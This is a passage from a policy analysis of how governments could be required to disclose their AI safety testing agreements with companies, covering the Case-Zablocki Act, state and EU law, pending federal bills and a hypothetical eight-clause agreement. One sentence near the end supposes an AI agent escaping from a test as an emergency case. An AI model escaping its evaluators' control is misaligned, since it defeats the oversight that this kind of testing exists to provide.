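The Huawei centre is the closest parallel to AI testing. In both cases the testers need a company's confidential technical material, get it through a negotiated arrangement and work closely with intelligence agencies. Both kinds of testing may also produce a general judgement about the company's competence, which is fairly safe to publish, and instructions for an attack, which are not. The Huawei board kept the two separate for seven years while a representative of the company sat beside the board's chair.

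The comparison is limited because a coding error in Huawei's products stops being dangerous once it is fixed, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. The centre aimed to examine each relevant product every two years and reported annually. AI companies may replace a model within months, so an annual report would often come too late for customers. The British government also had more bargaining power over Huawei than AISI has over American developers.

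Politics may matter as much as any of these. Huawei was a foreign company that many British politicians already distrusted, so ministers risked little at home by criticising it. The US government has a similar incentive to publish evaluations of Chinese AI models, as CAISI has done, but less incentive to publish findings that embarrass the American companies it wants to lead the world. The Huawei reports show that detailed criticism can be published safely, but they are weak evidence that a government would publish similar criticism of its own industry.

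## What could a disclosure rule for AI testing agreements require?

A disclosure rule could require a government to publish its testing agreements by a fixed date, leaving out only passages that would do harm if published. US law already sets a publication deadline for many non-binding agreements with foreign governments, but no similar law appears to cover AI testing agreements. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require companies, rather than governments, to make disclosures, and the main bills in Congress would mostly do the same.

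### Six designs

A public register would be the cheapest option. The evaluator would post an entry for each agreement within a couple of weeks of signing, giving the parties, the date, how long it lasts and whether it replaces an earlier one. One official could maintain it, since CAISI has announced agreements with only five companies. A register would have shown when CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements, a date NIST did not disclose. But it would not show which models, if any, a company had handed over unless the evaluator also listed each evaluation.

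A government could instead publish one standard text, as NIST did for cooperative research, and put sensitive details in confidential annexes. Officials would need longer to draft wording that suits every developer and would lose some freedom to bargain. The main weakness is that important terms may end up in the annexes. If the government published a promise of "timely access" but defined that as two days in an annex, the public text would mislead people. To prevent this, a rule could limit annexes to listed subjects and require the government to publish each annex's title, length and reason for secrecy.

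Some information, such as a launch date or an unrepaired flaw, is sensitive only for a while, and a rule could require its release after a fixed delay. Someone would then have to track the release dates and redact the documents when they fall due. The right delay is hard to choose because companies replace their models quickly. A rule could instead tie release to an event, such as the repair of a flaw, and also set a final date so that whoever controls the event can't postpone publication indefinitely.

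Customers would learn more from summaries of results than from the agreement itself. The evaluator could fill in the same one-page form for every model, recording the version, the number of days of testing, the risks tested, the main finding and what the company changed. This would take staff time, which is scarce at a centre as small as CAISI, and companies would argue over the wording. An evaluator that can choose which summaries to publish may leave out the embarrassing ones. Requiring it to publish a summary of every evaluation would prevent that, but might make some companies less willing to submit models.

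Closed reports would give legislators the full text of an agreement, including anything the public can't see. Legislators would need secure rooms and staff with clearance and technical knowledge. The main weakness is that customers and rival developers would learn nothing, and a legislator who thought the terms were poor couldn't explain why in public. Closed reports are most useful for passages the government has good reason to withhold.

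The most expensive design is an independent board that sees everything and reports publicly, as the board that oversaw Huawei's testing centre did. Unlike readers of a published agreement, its members could compare the terms with what the testers did. They would need clearance and technical skill, and many qualified people have worked for AI companies or may want to, which could create conflicts of interest. The board would also depend on whoever appoints it and controls its reports. Nothing required the Huawei board to keep reporting, but a statute could set a publication date for a new board and let it publish without a minister's approval.

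### The Case-Zablocki Act

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making international agreements that legislators sometimes did not know about. The Act covered only binding agreements until 2022, when Congress extended it to many non-binding ones. It did so after a Senate committee found that non-binding agreements had multiplied and left "increasingly less visibility" into American commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A rule for AI would also have to include non-binding agreements in order to cover memoranda of understanding, which the rule for US banks leaves out.

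The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* sets out the procedure. An agency that makes an agreement must send the text to the State Department within 15 days. Each month the department sends the new texts, with the legal authority for each, to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. It must publish binding agreements within 120 days after they take effect and new non-binding ones at least every 120 days. The "text" includes annexes and side letters agreed at about the same time, which makes it harder to hide a term in a second document. A 120-day limit would have required the government to publish the August 2026 framework, dated 31 July, by 28 November.

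Five categories are exempt from publication, including agreements on military operations, the terms of foreign aid, and technical details of projects whose main agreement is already public. The broadest exemption covers any agreement containing classified information or anything else US law protects from disclosure. Read literally, this exemption means that one protected sentence removes the duty to publish any of the document, although a FOIA request might still obtain the rest. An AI rule would work better if it exempted passages instead of whole agreements.

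The Act's duties don't apply to non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars think this exempts a considerable number of documents. An AI rule with the same gap might not cover the August 2026 framework, because the NSA is both part of the Defense Department and an intelligence agency. The government could reply that the Treasury and CISA were also in charge of the framework, but officials would be tempted to sign future agreements through the NSA.

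The Act doesn't cover CAISI's agreements with American companies because it applies only to dealings with foreign governments, international organisations and other foreign entities. Even then, it covers a non-binding document only if the document is likely to affect foreign policy significantly, or if the chair or most senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The 2024 agreement between the American and British governments on AI testing might qualify.

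In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee used the right to ask for the text of arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The administration responded by including the diplomatic notes in its report for May. A similar right in an AI rule would be most useful when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

The State Department has not fully complied with the Act. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits compliance, made seven recommendations, including more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, is suing over texts that it alleges the department published late or not at all. On 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed, reasoning that people can sue when the government denies them information that a statute requires it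 to publish. A statutory duty to publish AI agreements might therefore let outsiders sue without first making a FOIA request and waiting for a refusal, though some courts also require proof of further harm.

### What existing law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes and keep the original for five years.

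The requirement to disclose the "extent" of outside involvement gives companies wide discretion over what to report. A developer could probably comply by reporting that two outside organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks. It might not have to name CAISI, describe their agreement or separate CAISI's findings from its own.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, starting in 2028, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The main gap in all these laws is that they don't make federal agencies publish their agreements, which states have no power to require.

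The European Union relies less on agreements because its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and report serious incidents to regulators. They can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They must also send the Commission a report on each model and attach the evaluators' own reports if these are available and confidentiality obligations allow it.

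The public receives much less than the Commission. Under the code, companies publish only a summary of their report, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect the trade secrets, source code and security information they collect. That is reasonable for a company's technical files, but European customers may still know little about how thoroughly anyone tested a model.

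### What pending proposals would disclose

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. Like California's law, it would require a public report at each model's release, including how far third parties took part in assessing the model. It would also require developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department if, over three years, they have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development.

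The verifiers would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Each report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access, which would help readers tell a thorough review from a hurried one. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could challenge excessive redactions, and a Commerce Department official would have 30 days to review them. Ordinary readers could not bring a challenge, and the reports sent to the government would be exempt from FOIA.

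The bill's rules on delay are weaker. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone its public report, provided it sent the report to the Commerce Department. A release limited to trusted partners would probably qualify. The bill sets no limit on the delay, so a model that stayed with trusted partners for years might never have a public report.

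The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, but the public would see only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order could last 45 days and then lapse without anyone publishing it. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, less than half that time.

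The FRONTIER Act would not require agencies to publish their testing agreements. It would also stop states from setting their own rules on what developers must disclose about catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly. According to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

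Congress has not formally authorised CAISI (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). A Senate bill introduced in February would authorise it, according to MeriTalk, as would the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved by 29 votes to 0. None of the AI bills the committee approved had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

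The June text of the AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI's director make voluntary testing agreements and publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". Because the text would not require publication, it might not have prevented the White House from halting CAISI's reports in June. The Commerce Secretary would have to send Congress an annual report covering topics such as the centre's budget and goals, but the report would not have to list the centre's testing agreements.

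The same text would protect companies' information more strongly than current law does. Without a developer's consent, CAISI could not make public anything the developer gave it for its work, and FOIA would not apply. The developer would not have to show that it normally kept the information private, as it probably would under Exemption 4. A company might argue that this protection covered contract terms it had proposed. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating that signed agreements are not company information. The committee later replaced the June text with a version that made what the committee called "conforming and technical changes" and added a few new duties.

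Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would make testing compulsory. Introduced in November, it would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The Commerce Department would set the general terms in regulations, which federal agencies normally have to publish. Compulsory testing could therefore make the terms more public than voluntary testing does, even if the results stayed secret.

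AI companies have made proposals too. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI and write recent state laws into federal law before overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

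Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could see problems that a test of a finished model would miss. But they would also see more trade secrets, so companies would probably want stricter confidentiality terms. Congress would also have to decide who can read those terms and the test results, since making testing mandatory doesn't settle that.

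### An agreement of eight clauses

Suppose the government testing office and Larkspur AI, the invented company from the first section, sign an agreement in March for a model that Larkspur plans to launch in July. The table sorts the agreement's clauses.

| Clause | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Larkspur provides each major model 30 days before launch, with and without safeguards | Publish now | Shows how long the office has, without helping an attacker |
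| 2. The office tests for hacking and for help with biological and chemical weapons | Publish now | Customers can see which risks the office did not test |
| 3. A model fails if it completes four of ten simulated attacks | Withhold | Larkspur's rivals could train their models to complete only three |
| 4. The office keeps the model at a named site, and only named staff may open it | Withhold | The details would help a thief |
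| 5. Larkspur will launch its next model on 14 July | Publish later, on launch day | Rivals could time their own releases around it |
| 6. Larkspur's filter has two faults, described in detail | Publish later, after repair, or in outline after 90 days | Details would help attackers now, but an open-ended delay would reduce the pressure to fix the faults |
| 7. Larkspur has ten days to comment on a draft report but no veto | Publish now | Readers can judge how much influence the company had |
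| 8. Either side may leave with 30 days' notice | Publish now | Shows how easily the testing could end |

The public could read four of the eight clauses in March and at least the outline of six by mid-July. The office would list the subjects of the two withheld clauses and its reasons for withholding them. Legislators or an independent board could read all eight. But if the rule exempted any agreement containing protected information, as the Case-Zablocki Act does, the whole agreement would stay secret because of clauses 3 and 4.

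Larkspur might object to publishing clause 1, because other governments could then demand 30 days too. That could disadvantage Larkspur, but it is not a security risk. Publication also makes the clause easier to enforce. If a later summary showed that the office had received the model on 4 July, anyone could see that Larkspur had given it ten days instead of 30.

### Understandings that nobody writes down

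A rule that applies only to documents gives officials and companies a reason not to put their agreements in writing. They already make informal deals, such as OpenAI's limit on its models in June 2026. A company that wanted a veto over test reports could ask for it by phone and sign a published agreement that didn't mention it. Strict disclosure could then leave the public with a misleading text and new officials with no record of what their predecessors promised.

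The Case-Zablocki Act requires officials to write down the substance of oral international agreements. It does not clearly extend this duty to non-binding oral understandings, and the Congressional Research Service warns that courts might conclude Congress meant to exclude them. An AI rule would have to include them explicitly.

The duty could also depend on what officials do instead of what they sign, applying whenever an agency receives an unreleased model or asks a company to delay, limit or change a release. Officials would have 15 days to record who had asked for what and under which legal authority. Giving an agency access to a model usually leaves accounts and computer logs that an auditor can check, even if the parties arranged it by phone. The 2022 law that amended the Case-Zablocki Act also made the State Department set up a way for its staff to report agreements that had not been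 properly disclosed, and an AI rule could do the same.

Officials would have to spend time recording requests, and a duty to record every conversation would produce more records than anyone could read. The rule would therefore have to cover only requests that could affect testing or a release. In an emergency, such as an AI agent escaping from a test, officials could phone the company at once and write the record afterwards. The rule's main weakness is that pressure can be subtle. An official who remarks that a July launch would be "unhelpful" may have made a request, but both sides could later deny it.

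The FRONTIER Act instead makes its emergency orders the only lawful way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. This would help a company that wanted to resist, but one that preferred to comply quietly would have no reason to sue.
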